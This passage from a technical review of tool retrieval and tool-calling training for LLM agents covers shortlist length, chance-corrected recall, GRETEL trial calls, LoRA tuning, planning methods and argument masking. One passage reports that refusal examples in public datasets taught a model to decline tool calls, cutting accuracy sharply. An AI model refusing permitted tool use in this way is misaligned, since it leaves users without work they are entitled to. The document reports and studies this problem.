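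The methods also failed for different reasons. AnyTool usually found the API that the user wanted but stopped before finding those that supply its inputs, which was the main cause in 162 of its 241 incomplete AppWorld shortlists. COLT ranked 58% of the AppWorld APIs missing from its shortlists between 17th and 50th, where a reranker could still move them onto the shortlist. With e5-base, the problem extended well beyond midway APIs, as 283 of 323 incomplete shortlists lacked an API for one of the final goals.

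To check the effect on whole tasks, Zhang gave an agent the 16 APIs that COLT shortlisted for each of 60 AppWorld tasks and no way to search for more. The shortlist included every API needed for 21 of the tasks, and the agent completed all 21. It completed 2 of the other 39. When given exactly the APIs those 39 tasks needed, it completed 26 of them, so missing APIs caused most of the failures.

Partee and colleagues describe a commercial system that lets the agent split the task itself. The agent sends one or more task descriptions in a single search, and the system returns five tools for each description, using BM25, embeddings and a reranker that Arcade trained. On ToolRet, the system put every needed tool in the top ten for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25.

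On office workflows with 100 tools, however, listing all of them worked about as well as searching. Agents using the coding program Codex completed 276 of 327 sessions with the search system and 273 with the full list. Agents using Claude Code completed 74 of 81 with search and 76 with the full list. Searching lowered the overall bill by 13.6%, but the saving depended on needing few searches. Codex workflows with one search used a median of 28% fewer input tokens than with the full list, while those with three searches used 32% more. In Arcade's cost model, the full list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools.

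Zhang's two catalogues would also fit in a prompt, at about 65,000 and 59,000 tokens, but Zhang did not test an agent with the full lists.

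## Deciding how many candidates the model should see

Agents differ widely in how many APIs they show the calling model. Qin and colleagues included five, and Zhang included 16. A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right API, but it uses more tokens and contains more wrong APIs that the model could choose.

For a request that needs one API, the two effects multiply:

share of right choices = share of shortlists with the right API × share of those from which the model picks it

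*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* reports both factors for Claude Sonnet 4.6. BM25 ranked 370 functions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) for each of 120 requests, and Claude had to pick exactly one function from the shortlist:

| Shortlist | Right function present | Claude picked it when present | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 function | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
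| Variable length, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 functions | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Showing Claude five functions worked better than showing it one because coverage rose more than Claude's accuracy fell. Accuracy could have dropped to 77% (65.0 / 84.2) before the longer list gave worse results than a single function. Some of Claude's errors may also have been harmless, since the catalogue contains both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, whose names suggest they do the same thing.

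Adding a few more candidates does little to surface an API that the request never hints at. *TRACE* examines which tool definitions an agent should keep in memory. In its tests, BM25 ranked every needed tool in the top five for 60% of requests and in the top eight for 70%. A small language model did so for 63% and 66%. Most of the missing tools were for steps that the user had not mentioned.

### Correcting for chance

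Recall can only rise as the shortlist grows, even if the retriever picks tools at random. A random shortlist of *k* tools from a catalogue of *N* contains, on average, a share *k*/*N* of the needed ones. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this with a measure called Bits-over-Random (BoR):

BoR = log₂(*P*_obs / *P*_rand)

*P*_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains at least one suitable tool, and *P*_rand is the share that random selection would achieve. If *R* tools in the catalogue are suitable,

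*P*_rand = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the probability that a random shortlist misses every suitable tool. With one suitable tool, *P*_rand is *k*/*N*. A BoR of 0 means the retriever does no better than chance, and each additional bit doubles its success rate relative to chance.

Take a catalogue of 50 tools with one right answer per request. Suppose the retriever includes it 80% of the time at *k* = 5 and 96% of the time at *k* = 25:

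| | *k* = 5 | *k* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Success by chance | 5/50 = 10% | 25/50 = 50% |
| Retriever's success | 80% | 96% |
| BoR | log₂ 8 = 3.00 | log₂ 1.92 = 0.94 |
| Highest possible BoR | log₂ 10 = 3.32 | log₂ 2 = 1.00 |
| Tokens, at 400 per specification | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The longer shortlist has higher recall, but a random shortlist of the same length would succeed half the time. Once the success rate levels off, each doubling of the shortlist length *k* reduces the retriever's advantage over random selection by one bit.

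When several tools are suitable, random selection does almost as well as a good retriever at shorter shortlist lengths. In the team's example of 58 tools, four of them suitable, even a perfect retriever scores only 1.7 bits with a shortlist of five, 0.28 bits with 20 and zero with all 58. They advise against lengthening the shortlist further once the highest possible BoR falls below about 0.1 bits, which they estimate happens when *kR*/*N* reaches 3 to 5.

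For a catalogue with one right answer, that advice hardly limits the number of candidates. With 50 tools, the highest possible BoR is log₂(50/*k*), which stays above 0.1 until *k* reaches 47. BoR also understates serious misses. In one of the team's document-search comparisons, two systems with recall of 85.7% and 98.7% differed by only 0.2 bits. The same gap in API search would make an agent far worse, because it would lack the right API for about 14% of requests instead of 1%.

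Counting a shortlist as a success if it contains any suitable tool also makes little sense for multi-step requests. If a request needs three particular tools out of 50, a random shortlist of 25 contains at least one of them 88% of the time but all three only 12% of the time. The operator can correct completeness for chance in the same way, using 12% as the chance rate.

BoR measures what the retriever contributes, not how well the calling model uses the list. To test how the number of documents affects a model, Repantis and colleagues had a model classify newsgroup posts using retrieved documents. With BM25 as the retriever, accuracy fell from 66% with 10 documents to 50% with 100. With a neural retriever, it fell from 68% to 58%. Each figure is based on 50 questions, and this experiment used documents rather than tools, so the Claude test is more relevant to an API agent.

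### Varying the length by request

The variable shortlists in the Claude test came from a small program that the researchers trained with a reward based on BoR. The program goes down the ranked tools one at a time and uses their scores to determine whether to stop. If the list contains the right tool when it stops, the reward is log₂(*N*/*k*), which gives shorter lists a larger reward. Otherwise, the reward is zero. Each step also carries a small penalty.

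The researchers recommend no single length, and the program's averages varied widely. Each request had 100 candidates in MetaTool, another tool-selection benchmark, compared with 50 in ToolBench and all 370 in BFCL.

| Benchmark and retriever | Average length | Right tool present | With a fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, BM25 | 7.4 | 90.3% | 87.5% with 20, 90.8% with 50 |
| BFCL, embeddings | 1.4 | 85.0% | 97.5% with 5 |
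| MetaTool, embeddings | 2.3 | 73.3% | 74.7% with 3 |
| MetaTool, BM25 | 80.7 | 96.2% | 83.7% with 50 |
| ToolBench, embeddings | 4.4 | 61.9% | 64.7% with 5, 77.3% with 20 |

The 80.7 results from poor retrieval. BM25 ranked the right tool first for only a third of the MetaTool requests, and its scores didn't help the program decide where to stop. An operator who sees this pattern should replace the retriever before adjusting *k*. With good rankings, a very short list can be enough. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the right tool was among the first three for 97.1% of requests in a catalogue of 121 tools.

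The case for varying the length of the list is weaker than the headline results suggest, because those results leave out every request whose list lacked the right function. Among the remaining requests, Claude picked the right function 93.1% of the time from the variable lists and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. The gap was widest for the 23 requests where BM25 had ranked the right function second to fifth, at 76.8% against 60.9%. But the variable lists contained the function for only 62.3% of those requests, so Claude got about 48% of them right, compared with 61% when it always saw five. Across all 120 requests, Claude got two more right with the fixed list, which is effectively a tie.

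A simpler method is to cut the list where the scores drop sharply. *MagicSelector* combines this drop with a sudden change in meaning between one tool and the next. It avoids a fixed score threshold because a tool needed for one part of a long request can have a low score.

### What one wrong document does

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when a model relies on a retriever that is often wrong. Its catalogue had 1,645 APIs, each loading a machine-learning model from one of three public collections. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each API. The team trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on these requests, attaching the correct API's documentation to each one with an instruction to use it for reference. They call this retriever-aware training.

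At test time, the retriever supplied only its top-ranked document. The first row below is a version of the model that the team trained and tested without documents. The other rows show the model with retriever-aware training:

| Document in the prompt | TorchHub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.7% | 83.8% |
| BM25's first choice | 40.3% | 17.0% | 41.9% |
| First choice of an OpenAI-based retriever | 61.8% | 47.5% | 65.0% |
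| The correct one | 67.2% | 91.3% | 94.2% |

On all three collections, the model did better than the version without documents when it was given the correct document, and much worse when it was given BM25's choice. On HuggingFace, 76.6% of its answers with BM25 were real APIs that didn't fit the request and only 6.4% were invented APIs, so the model evidently tended to use whichever API it was shown.

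Training only on correct documents probably encouraged this, since the model never had a reason to reject one. But GPT-4, which didn't have that training, also scored only 16.5% on HuggingFace when given the document BM25 retrieved, compared with 85.1% when given the correct one. A shortlist of several APIs at least gives the model an alternative when the top result is wrong.

A model that relies on the document can adapt to API changes without retraining. When Patil and colleagues edited an API's documentation to refer to a newer version of an image model, Gorilla's call changed to match.

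Poor retrieval can also cause errors in the arguments. In part of *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), most retrievers found only a little over half of the needed tools, and Claude models then made more errors in choosing tools and filling in parameters.

### When a substitute is as good

Qin and colleagues got a much more encouraging result. Their trained model completed 67.3% of ToolBench tasks with the retriever's top five APIs and 66.7% with the reference APIs. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the model's solutions to a baseline agent's in 63.1% of cases with the retrieved APIs and 60.0% with the reference APIs.

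Retrieved APIs did better in three of the six groups of tasks and worse in the other three, with changes ranging from a gain of 7.0 points to a loss of 8.5. The judge agreed with people on only 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions, so the average difference of 0.6 points means little. It is safer to conclude that retrieval did no overall harm.

The retriever must have missed some of the reference APIs, so even that result needs an explanation. The team's explanation, that substitutes made up for the missing APIs, is plausible. For requests whose labelled tool had at least one known equivalent, Zhu and colleagues found that an embedding model ranked an equivalent in its top ten 79.4% of the time and the labelled tool 76.1% of the time.

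Other tests gave less favourable results. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did clearly worse with tools chosen by an untrained retriever than with the labelled ones, though that retriever searched a larger catalogue and ranked the tools much less accurately. The 67.3% also depends heavily on which tasks are used. On a filtered version of ToolBench, *AnyTool* (2024) reports 18.9% for the same retriever and calling model, and 36.6% when GPT-4 made the calls.

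Missing an API matters less when the catalogue contains substitutes. RapidAPI has many services that do the same job, so an agent can often complete a request even if the retriever misses one of them. TMDB has only one endpoint for a film's keywords, and an agent limited to TMDB cannot complete a request that needs those keywords unless that endpoint is among its candidates.

### Examples for APIs that look alike

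A short list can still be confusing if its entries are nearly identical. Kong and colleagues had this problem with their commercial security system, whose 45 APIs serve only 11 core functions. Their solution, the Demo Selector, adds worked examples to the prompt:

1. The software embeds the request and compares it with a store of solved examples.
2. If any example exceeds a similarity threshold, the software adds the most similar ones to the prompt.
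3. If none does, it falls back on more general examples of how to use the relevant APIs.

For a request about a television series, a solved example could show that the agent must search for series, not films, and pass the resulting id to the television keywords endpoint. The descriptions of the film and television endpoints may be too similar to make this clear.

The examples had a very large effect:

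| Set-up | Calls executed correctly |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, APIs chosen by experts | 38.9% |
| Untrained model, retrieved APIs | 43.3% |
| Trained model, retrieved APIs | 80.0% |
| Untrained model, APIs chosen by experts, with examples | 95.6% |
| Trained model, retrieved APIs, with examples | 96.7% |

With examples, the untrained model did almost as well as the trained one, so an operator with a few dozen similar APIs should try examples before paying for training. But the test had only about 100 questions, all from one system. If the store contained close matches to those questions, the examples would have contained most of the answer. Kong and colleagues did not test the Demo Selector on ToolBench.

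The model scored slightly higher with retrieved APIs than with the APIs the experts chose, by about four questions. The team suggests that the order of the APIs in the prompt caused the difference.

Training can also teach the model to tell similar candidates apart. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) restricts searches to a single category, such as finance, for the first 30% of the training data, so the model has to choose among results that resemble each other.

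### Trying the candidates before ranking them

Some differences between APIs appear only when the software calls them. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GRETEL*, test each retrieved candidate before the final ranking:

1. A language model tries to fill in the API's parameters from the request. If it can't, the trial counts as a failure.
2. The software makes the call and records the reply or the error.
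3. If the call returns an error, a language model can write a plausible reply in its place.
4. A language model reranks all the candidates using this evidence.

In one example, a user wants a one-way flight from San Francisco to New York. The API that the retriever ranks first requires an airline code that the user didn't give, so it drops out. The second-ranked API returns valid flights and moves to the top.

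On ToolBench's single-tool requests, the method raised the pass rate with ten candidates from 69.0% to 82.6%. The published results contain an error, however. Recall is 88.3% for the first five candidates and 86.7% for the first ten, although recall can't fall as a list grows. A separate test on 10,000 requests shows where the improvement came from:

| Ranking | Pass rate with five candidates |
|---|---|
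| Retriever alone | 52.5% |
| Reranking by a language model, without trials | 58.1% |
| Reranking with real calls | 58.5% |
| Reranking with real calls and invented replies | 62.9% |

Real API calls gave GRETEL only a 0.4-point gain over ordinary reranking. Most of its advantage over the reranker came from replies that a language model made up for failed calls, so the results are weak evidence that executing calls helps.

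Wu and colleagues also report that 85% of the top-five candidates failed their trials. The model couldn't build a valid call for 42% of the candidates, 25% returned an empty or irrelevant reply, and for 18% the call itself failed. But if a request needs only one API, four out of five candidates (80%) should be unsuitable anyway.

The method could also do harm in multi-step tasks. The user who asks for a film's keywords gives a title, but the keywords endpoint needs an id, so a trial call would fail and GRETEL would move a necessary API down the list. To avoid this, the software would have to run the film search first and use its output in the trial.

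Side effects are a more serious risk. Trying five ways to send a message could send it five times, and trying a payment API could create a real invoice. A sandbox isolates the agent's own software, but a call to a live service can still change data there. GRETEL covers only APIs that keep no information between calls. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* used only tools that read data in its tests on real servers. An operator should also limit trials on live services to such tools, and use a test account to try anything that writes, sends, buys or deletes.

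### When no API fits

A retriever that always returns *k* tools will return some even when none is suitable. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* describes 49 test requests on a live catalogue of 2,000 tools. Four of the requests, including one that needed a web scraper, had no matching tool. A request that named Slack could be met with Microsoft Teams, which the company uses for the same purpose, but a rule requiring a close match in wording would have rejected it.

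A score cut-off can handle such cases, but it's easy to set too high. Suppose 8% of requests have no suitable API, and a cut-off catches 60% of them but also withholds tools from 10% of the others. For every 1,000 requests, it would prevent 48 misleading shortlists and discard 92 useful ones.

The software should also state clearly when it finds nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites evidence that agents treat an empty result as data and that an explicit error flag stops them from making up an answer. Its own tests, on document search, show that the wording of a refusal affects whether the agent stops. *MemTool* (2025) instructs the agent to search again or tell the user that it can't help.

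### Setting the length on one's own data

The best length depends on the retriever, the calling model and the requests, so an operator has to measure it:

1. Collect a few hundred real requests and label every API each one needs, including acceptable substitutes. Add requests that no API can answer. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) makes these about a third of its 1,749 examples. Set aside part of the collection for a final check.
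2. Retrieve 50 candidates per request and compute completeness for lengths of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Do this separately for requests that need one API and those that need several.
3. Compare each result with chance. If only very long lists do well, improve the specifications or the retriever first. If the missing APIs serve intermediate steps, add a dependency graph or let the agent search again.
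4. Run the calling model with each promising length, keeping the candidates in the same order. Record task success, tokens and the number of steps.
5. Choose the shortest length whose task success is about as good as the best. On 200 requests, a difference of two points is only four requests, so look at which ones changed.
6. If the model confuses similar APIs at that length, add worked examples and repeat step 4.
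7. Try several score cut-offs for returning nothing. Count both the unsuitable shortlists each one prevents and the useful ones it discards, weighted by how often each kind of request occurs in real use.
8. Check the chosen length and cut-off on the requests set aside, and repeat the procedure after any major change to the catalogue, the retriever or the calling model.

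## Training the model to plan calls and fill arguments

Even with a good shortlist of APIs, the calling model has to choose which ones to call and in what order, give each parameter a value, and turn the responses into an answer. Small open models usually have to learn this through instruction tuning on worked examples.

### What one training record contains

A training record pairs what the model will read when it handles a request with what it should write. In *GenesisFunc* (2026), which generates data for function calling, the input is a system prompt, a pool of tools and the user's request, and the output is the call. Tasks with several calls need longer records because the reply to each call becomes part of the input for the next step. Qin and colleagues therefore train on whole conversations.

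For a model that makes one call at a time, GOAT's film example would become this record:

| Part | Content | Written by | Carries loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | How to call an API and when to stop | Developer | No |
| Shortlist | Specifications of the film search, the keywords endpoint and three others | Retriever | No |
| Request | Get the keywords for the 1994 film "The Shawshank Redemption" | User | No |
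| Call 1 | `GET /search/movie` with the title, year 1994, region "US" and no adult titles | Model | Yes |
| Reply 1 | A list of films, including one with id 278 | TMDB | No |
| Call 2 | `GET /movie/{movie_id}/keywords` with `movie_id` 278 | Model | Yes |
| Reply 2 | A list of keywords | TMDB | No |
| Answer | The keywords are prison, friendship, corruption and others | Model | Yes |

During training, the model predicts every token in the record from the tokens before it. The loss measures how little probability it gave to the right ones:

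*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *m*ₜ is 1 if the model should write that token and 0 if not, and *M* is the number of tokens with *m*ₜ = 1. A recorded token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 if the probability is 0.01.

In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compute the loss only on the model's own turns. Including TMDB's replies would train the model to make up TMDB's data. The loss normally covers the whole call, including argument values, so this record also trains the model to write `region "US"`. Min and colleagues avoid this by masking the argument values.

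The three unneeded specifications give the model practice in ignoring irrelevant APIs. Kong and colleagues added irrelevant APIs to their training prompts and shuffled the order. On their ToolBench sample, tuning raised accuracy from 53.3% to 86.7% when the model was given retrieved APIs, well above what the untuned model achieved with the correct APIs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the added APIs.

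Training on stored records requires no live API calls. But the earlier calls in those records are always correct, so the model isn't trained to continue after its own mistakes, as it has to in use.

### What low-rank adaptation changes

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the model uses

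*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small, and *α* sets the strength of the addition. Min and colleagues use *r* = 8 and *α* = 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the number of weights to train is:

- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many

This saves a lot of memory. Min and colleagues tuned their models on a single graphics card, and the LoRA tuning in *GenesisFunc* took about 30 minutes on one.

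LoRA can also give better results than full fine-tuning. Laskar and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-4B, training and testing on each of three public datasets. These are the shares of examples for which the model reproduced every reference call:

| Dataset | Untuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen | 76.6% | 88.0% | 80.4% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 30.4% | 22.8% |
| Glaive | 45.3% | 47.6% | 44.1% |

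Full fine-tuning made the model worse on two of the three datasets, probably because LoRA preserves more of what the model could already do. This comparison covers only one model size.

A small model can also overfit to the format of its training calls. *STAR* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised tuning fit a 0.6-billion-parameter model so closely to JSON calls that it failed on a benchmark with Python-style calls.

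### Where an argument value comes from

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Chain*, distinguish three sources for an argument:

1. **The request.** The user gives the film's title and year.
2. **Another API's output.** The id 278 comes from the film search.
3. **A question to the user.** If someone asks for the keywords of "that prison film", the agent should ask which one.

The method uses these cases to plan backwards by prompting the model, without training it. For the film request, the model first selects the API that delivers the final result, the keywords endpoint. The request contains no `movie_id`, so the model looks for an API that returns one and selects the film search. The search needs a title, which is in the request, so the plan is complete and the software can run the calls in forward order.

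Zhang and colleagues tested the method with ChatGPT on 1,550 tasks whose calls depend on one another. It planned 92.1% of them correctly when it filled all the arguments of an API together and could see which other APIs were available. When it filled one argument at a time, accuracy fell to 74.2%. For example, it entered London as both the departure point and the destination for a flight from London to Los Angeles.

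Accuracy fell to 38.7% when the model had to search the request for values before it was given the other APIs. When asked to book a room for Jack, it entered "Jack" as the employee id because it hadn't been given the API that converts names to ids. Putting a film's title in `movie_id` is the same mistake. A training record should therefore include the specifications of both the API that needs a missing value and the API that supplies it.

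Common training data does little to teach a model the third case, asking the user. The prompts for ToolBench instructed ChatGPT to include the required values in each request. GOAT's pipeline takes every value from an earlier output or makes it up.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, used LoRA to tune Qwen3-4B on simulated office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and sending emails. The model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 52% to 81% on a harder set with new kinds of task and extra tools. But teaching it to ask for clarification was hard, and none of the tuned versions learned to ask which person the user meant when a request named a contact ambiguously.

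Training a model on examples of declining to call a tool can lower its accuracy. When Kovalenko and Redchych included the refusals found in widely used public datasets, accuracy on one part of the BFCL benchmark fell from 88.0% to 31.4% because the model had learned not to call tools. Filtering out those refusals raised accuracy to 84.8%. They also found that examples of declining when a tool is missing did not teach the model to decline an off-topic request. An operator probably needs separate examples for a missing value, a missing tool and a request that needs no tool.

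### Planning at once, step by step or with a search

A model can plan the whole sequence before any call runs. For the film request, it names the search and then the keywords endpoint, and fills in each call's arguments once the earlier replies are available. Or it can choose one call at a time, reading each reply before choosing the next. In ReAct, the best-known version of this second method, the model also writes a short reason before each call.

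The two methods tend to fail in different ways. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 500 of their tasks by hand and found that planning the whole sequence at once, without examples in the prompt, produced 33 plans with the wrong final API and 132 with a wrong argument. ReAct produced 91 with the wrong final API, as it often stopped before the last call, but only 70 with a wrong argument. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 69.0% and 70.1%. Backward planning reduced both kinds of error, to 20 wrong final APIs and 40 wrong arguments. These tests used a 2023 model and gave it only the APIs that each task needed, so they don't show how well the methods work when the shortlist contains many similar APIs.

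Qin and colleagues add a way to go back:

1. The model makes one call at a time, as in ReAct.
2. If it makes no progress, it calls a special function to give up on that path.
3. The software returns to an earlier step, shows the model what it has already tried there and asks for something different.
4. The search ends when one path produces a final answer, or when the budget runs out.

If the model never gives up on a path, the search costs no more than ReAct. These are the average pass rates on ToolBench when the models received the correct APIs:

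| Model | ReAct | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, tuned on ToolBench | 29.0% | 66.7% |

More than half of the tuned model's successes depended on the search. However, the scoring rules favour a method that tries more APIs, because a run also passes if the agent tries them all, gets nothing useful and gives up. Backtracking in the search also doesn't undo a call that has already sent a message or made a booking.

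Min and colleagues compared planning methods before and after GOAT training. In two of the four, the model first writes a plain-language instruction for each step, and the retriever searches separately for each instruction. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on seen tasks that combine APIs from different tools:

| Planning method | Selection accuracy | Invocation accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
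| Whole sequence | 9.7% → 59.4% | 2.9% → 26.5% | 7.2% → 12.3% |
| Whole sequence, with step instructions | 19.2% → 52.8% | 12.6% → 24.7% | 8.7% → 7.2% |
| ReAct | 7.9% → 57.6% | 1.3% → 15.3% | 5.8% → 6.7% |
| ReAct, with step instructions | 20.6% → 35.8% | 4.7% → 19.8% | 10.1% → 7.2% |

Step instructions helped the untrained model choose APIs but hurt the trained one, possibly because the retriever had been trained on whole requests and handled the shorter instructions less well. For both methods that used step instructions, the success rate fell after training, even though the calls matched the references much more often. The larger drop, 2.9 points, amounts to about ten tasks at most, and every figure comes from a single run.

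Planning the whole sequence worked best after training and had the highest success rate on tasks within one tool. Its advantage over ReAct came mostly from filling in arguments better, since the two chose APIs about equally well. The test suits this method, because the seen tasks repeat call sequences from the training data and the model rarely has to change its plan. Kong and colleagues think it is hard to tell which approach is better in general.

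Kovalenko and Redchych let the model write several dependent calls in one turn. To get a film's keywords, for example, the model would write the search call and the keywords call together, with a reference such as `$1.results[0].id` in place of the film's id. The software would fill in the id after the search. Their tuned model used about a third as many output tokens as the untuned one. But the model has to choose the first result before reading any of them, so this method suits searches whose first result is reliable.

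### GOAT's results on seen and unseen APIs

These are the full results for Llama-3-8B when it planned the whole sequence at once:

| Tasks | Selection accuracy | Invocation accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, across tools | 9.7% → 59.4% | 2.9% → 26.5% | 7.2% → 12.3% |
| Seen, within one tool | 18.2% → 69.1% | 6.6% → 33.8% | 7.9% → 16.5% |
| Unseen, across tools | 15.5% → 42.5% | 7.7% → 19.8% | 13.5% → 21.2% |
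| Unseen, within one tool | 18.5% → 42.3% | 10.5% → 23.5% | 21.2% → 28.8% |

The gains come from a trained retriever, a tuned calling model and argument masking. Masking accounts for about 15 of the 50 points of selection accuracy gained on seen tasks across tools. The rest comes from the retriever and the tuning together, and no published test measures their effects separately.

Success rates were higher on unseen tasks than on seen ones even before training, so the unseen tasks are probably easier and it is safer to compare gains. Training raised selection accuracy by about 50 points on seen tasks but by only 24 to 27 on unseen ones. The success rate, however, rose by similar amounts on both, by 5.1 and 8.6 points on seen tasks and by 7.7 and 7.6 on unseen ones. Much of the extra gain in selection accuracy on seen tasks therefore seems to have come from learning the particular sequences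 in the references, which did little to help the model solve tasks.

The benefit also depends on the model. Qwen2-7B's selection accuracy on seen tasks across tools rose from 9.4% to only 22.4%, and its success rate barely changed. Llama-3-70B's selection accuracy rose from 15.3% to 59.5%, although the same model had generated the training data.

### Why GPT-4.1 solved more tasks with fewer matching calls

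On seen tasks across tools, the untuned GPT-4.1 solved more than twice as many tasks as the trained Llama-3-8B, even though it made far fewer matching calls. The same pattern held within one tool, where GPT-4.1 had a selection accuracy of 45.4% and a success rate of 51.3%.

GPT-4.1 often solved tasks with calls that differed from the reference calls. A task gets an invocation accuracy of 1 only if the model's calls are exactly the reference calls. GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9% across tools, so it matched the full reference on at most 10.9% of the tasks. It solved 27.4%, so at least 16.5% of all tasks, or 60% of those it solved, involved different calls. Similarly, its selection accuracy was 22.7%, so it solved at least 4.7% of the tasks with a different set of functions.

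These figures assume that the judge, which was also GPT-4.1, was right about which tasks were solved. The judge's instructions don't mention the reference solution, so a solution with a substitute API, an extra call or a different but sensible argument could still be judged successful. Qin and colleagues set no fixed reference path for ToolBench because they considered the number of valid paths unlimited. Human experts often disagreed about which of two paths was better.

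The retriever may also have led GPT-4.1 to choose substitutes. If GPT-4.1 used the untrained retriever, which found only 30% of the needed APIs, many of the reference APIs were missing from its shortlist.

The trained Llama-3-8B's accuracy was higher than its success rate partly because accuracy gives partial credit for incomplete solutions. Different routes don't explain why it solved so few tasks, but a comparison with the trained Llama-3-70B suggests that the small model also makes poor use of API replies. On tasks within one tool, the larger model had a lower invocation accuracy (28.9% against 33.8%) but a much higher success rate (30.9% against 16.5%). It may have written better answers from similar replies or found more valid alternative routes. On tasks across tools, the two models' success rates differed by less than two percentage points.

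An operator can test answer writing separately by giving each model the same requests and recorded API replies, then asking only for the final answer. If the small model fails this test, more training on API calls is unlikely to help much.

### Whether newer models still gain from tuning

Tuning still helps newer open models, though larger ones gain less. Laskar and colleagues tuned six Qwen3 models with LoRA on each of three datasets, and all 18 tuned models improved on test data from the same source as their training data. On APIGen, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.0% to 85.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 78.3% to 88.7%.

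The gains don't always carry over to other data. Models tuned on Glaive, where most examples contain no call, averaged 64.8% on APIGen, below the untuned average of 73.7%. A mixture of the three datasets was the safest choice. By contrast, *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that the older Qwen2.5 models also improved on several outside benchmarks.

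Salesforce used reinforcement learning to further train a much stronger open model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Salesforce Koa*). The model's developer had already trained it well beyond next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely.

Training raised the success rate of Salesforce's model on 97 simulated business tasks from 79% to 87%, or about eight more tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 91% without any such training. On a set of Salesforce tool calls labelled by people, the share with both the right tool and the right arguments rose from 81.9% to 84.8%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-5.5. Salesforce was testing its own model, partly on private data, but the results suggest that training on a company's own tools can still help a strong open model.

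Supervised tuning on worked examples gave mixed results from the same starting point. It raised the score on single-turn business requests from 84% to 88%, slightly more than reinforcement learning did. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, it lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 59.5%. Chen and colleagues note that the comparison might differ for a model without earlier reinforcement learning. The finished model's BFCL score for recognising when no available function fits also fell, from 71.7% to 63.8%.

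## Keeping the model from memorising argument values

A model tuned on a small catalogue sees the same parameters many times. Min and colleagues generated 8,570 training records for TMDB's 54 APIs. Even at two calls per record, the average API would appear more than 300 times in each of the three training passes. If most film searches in those records have 1994 as the `year`, the model can lower its loss by learning that `year` is usually 1994. It may then write 1994 even when a user asks for a film from 1972.

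Min and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA tuning tended to make their model overfit to the argument values in its training data. They support this with accuracy scores, not with a count of memorised values. Their remedy is argument masking, which leaves the tokens of argument values out of the training loss.

### A test that swaps the values

Tests that reuse training values can't detect this fault, because a model that reads the request and a model that repeats its training data write the same call. A better test keeps the structure of the request and changes the values. Here are three versions of the film request, for a model whose training records often contained 1994:

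| Request | Right `year` | Sign of memorising |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the keywords for the 1994 film The Shawshank Redemption" | 1994 | None, since reading and memory give the same value |
| "Get the keywords for the 1972 film The Godfather" | 1972 | 1994 |
| "Get the keywords for The Godfather" | Left out | 1994 |

If the model answers the third request with 1972, it probably knows the film's date from its original training, which is harmless. The tester can also change values in the API replies, for example by replacing the id 278 in TMDB's recorded reply with an arbitrary number. The model's keywords call should then contain the new number.

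The seen tasks in GOATBench can partly reveal whether a model has memorised argument values, because a model that had memorised only the values would choose the right functions but lose points on invocation accuracy.

### The masked loss, token by token

The masked loss, like the ordinary tuning loss, is the mean of −log *p* over the tokens with weight 1, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The only difference is that argument values have weight 0.

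The next table applies this to the film search call in GOAT's training record. The probabilities are invented, and each row counts as one token, although a real model would split some rows into several.

| Piece of the call | Probability | −log *p* | Ordinary weight | Masked weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "` | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| `GET /search/movie` | 0.60 | 0.511 | 1 | 1 |
| `", "arguments": {` | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
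| `"query": ` | 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 1 |
| `"The Shawshank Redemption"` | 0.80 | 0.223 | 1 | 0 |
| `, "year": ` | 0.70 | 0.357 | 1 | 1 |
| `1994` | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 | 0 |
| `, "region": ` | 0.30 | 1.204 | 1 | 1 |
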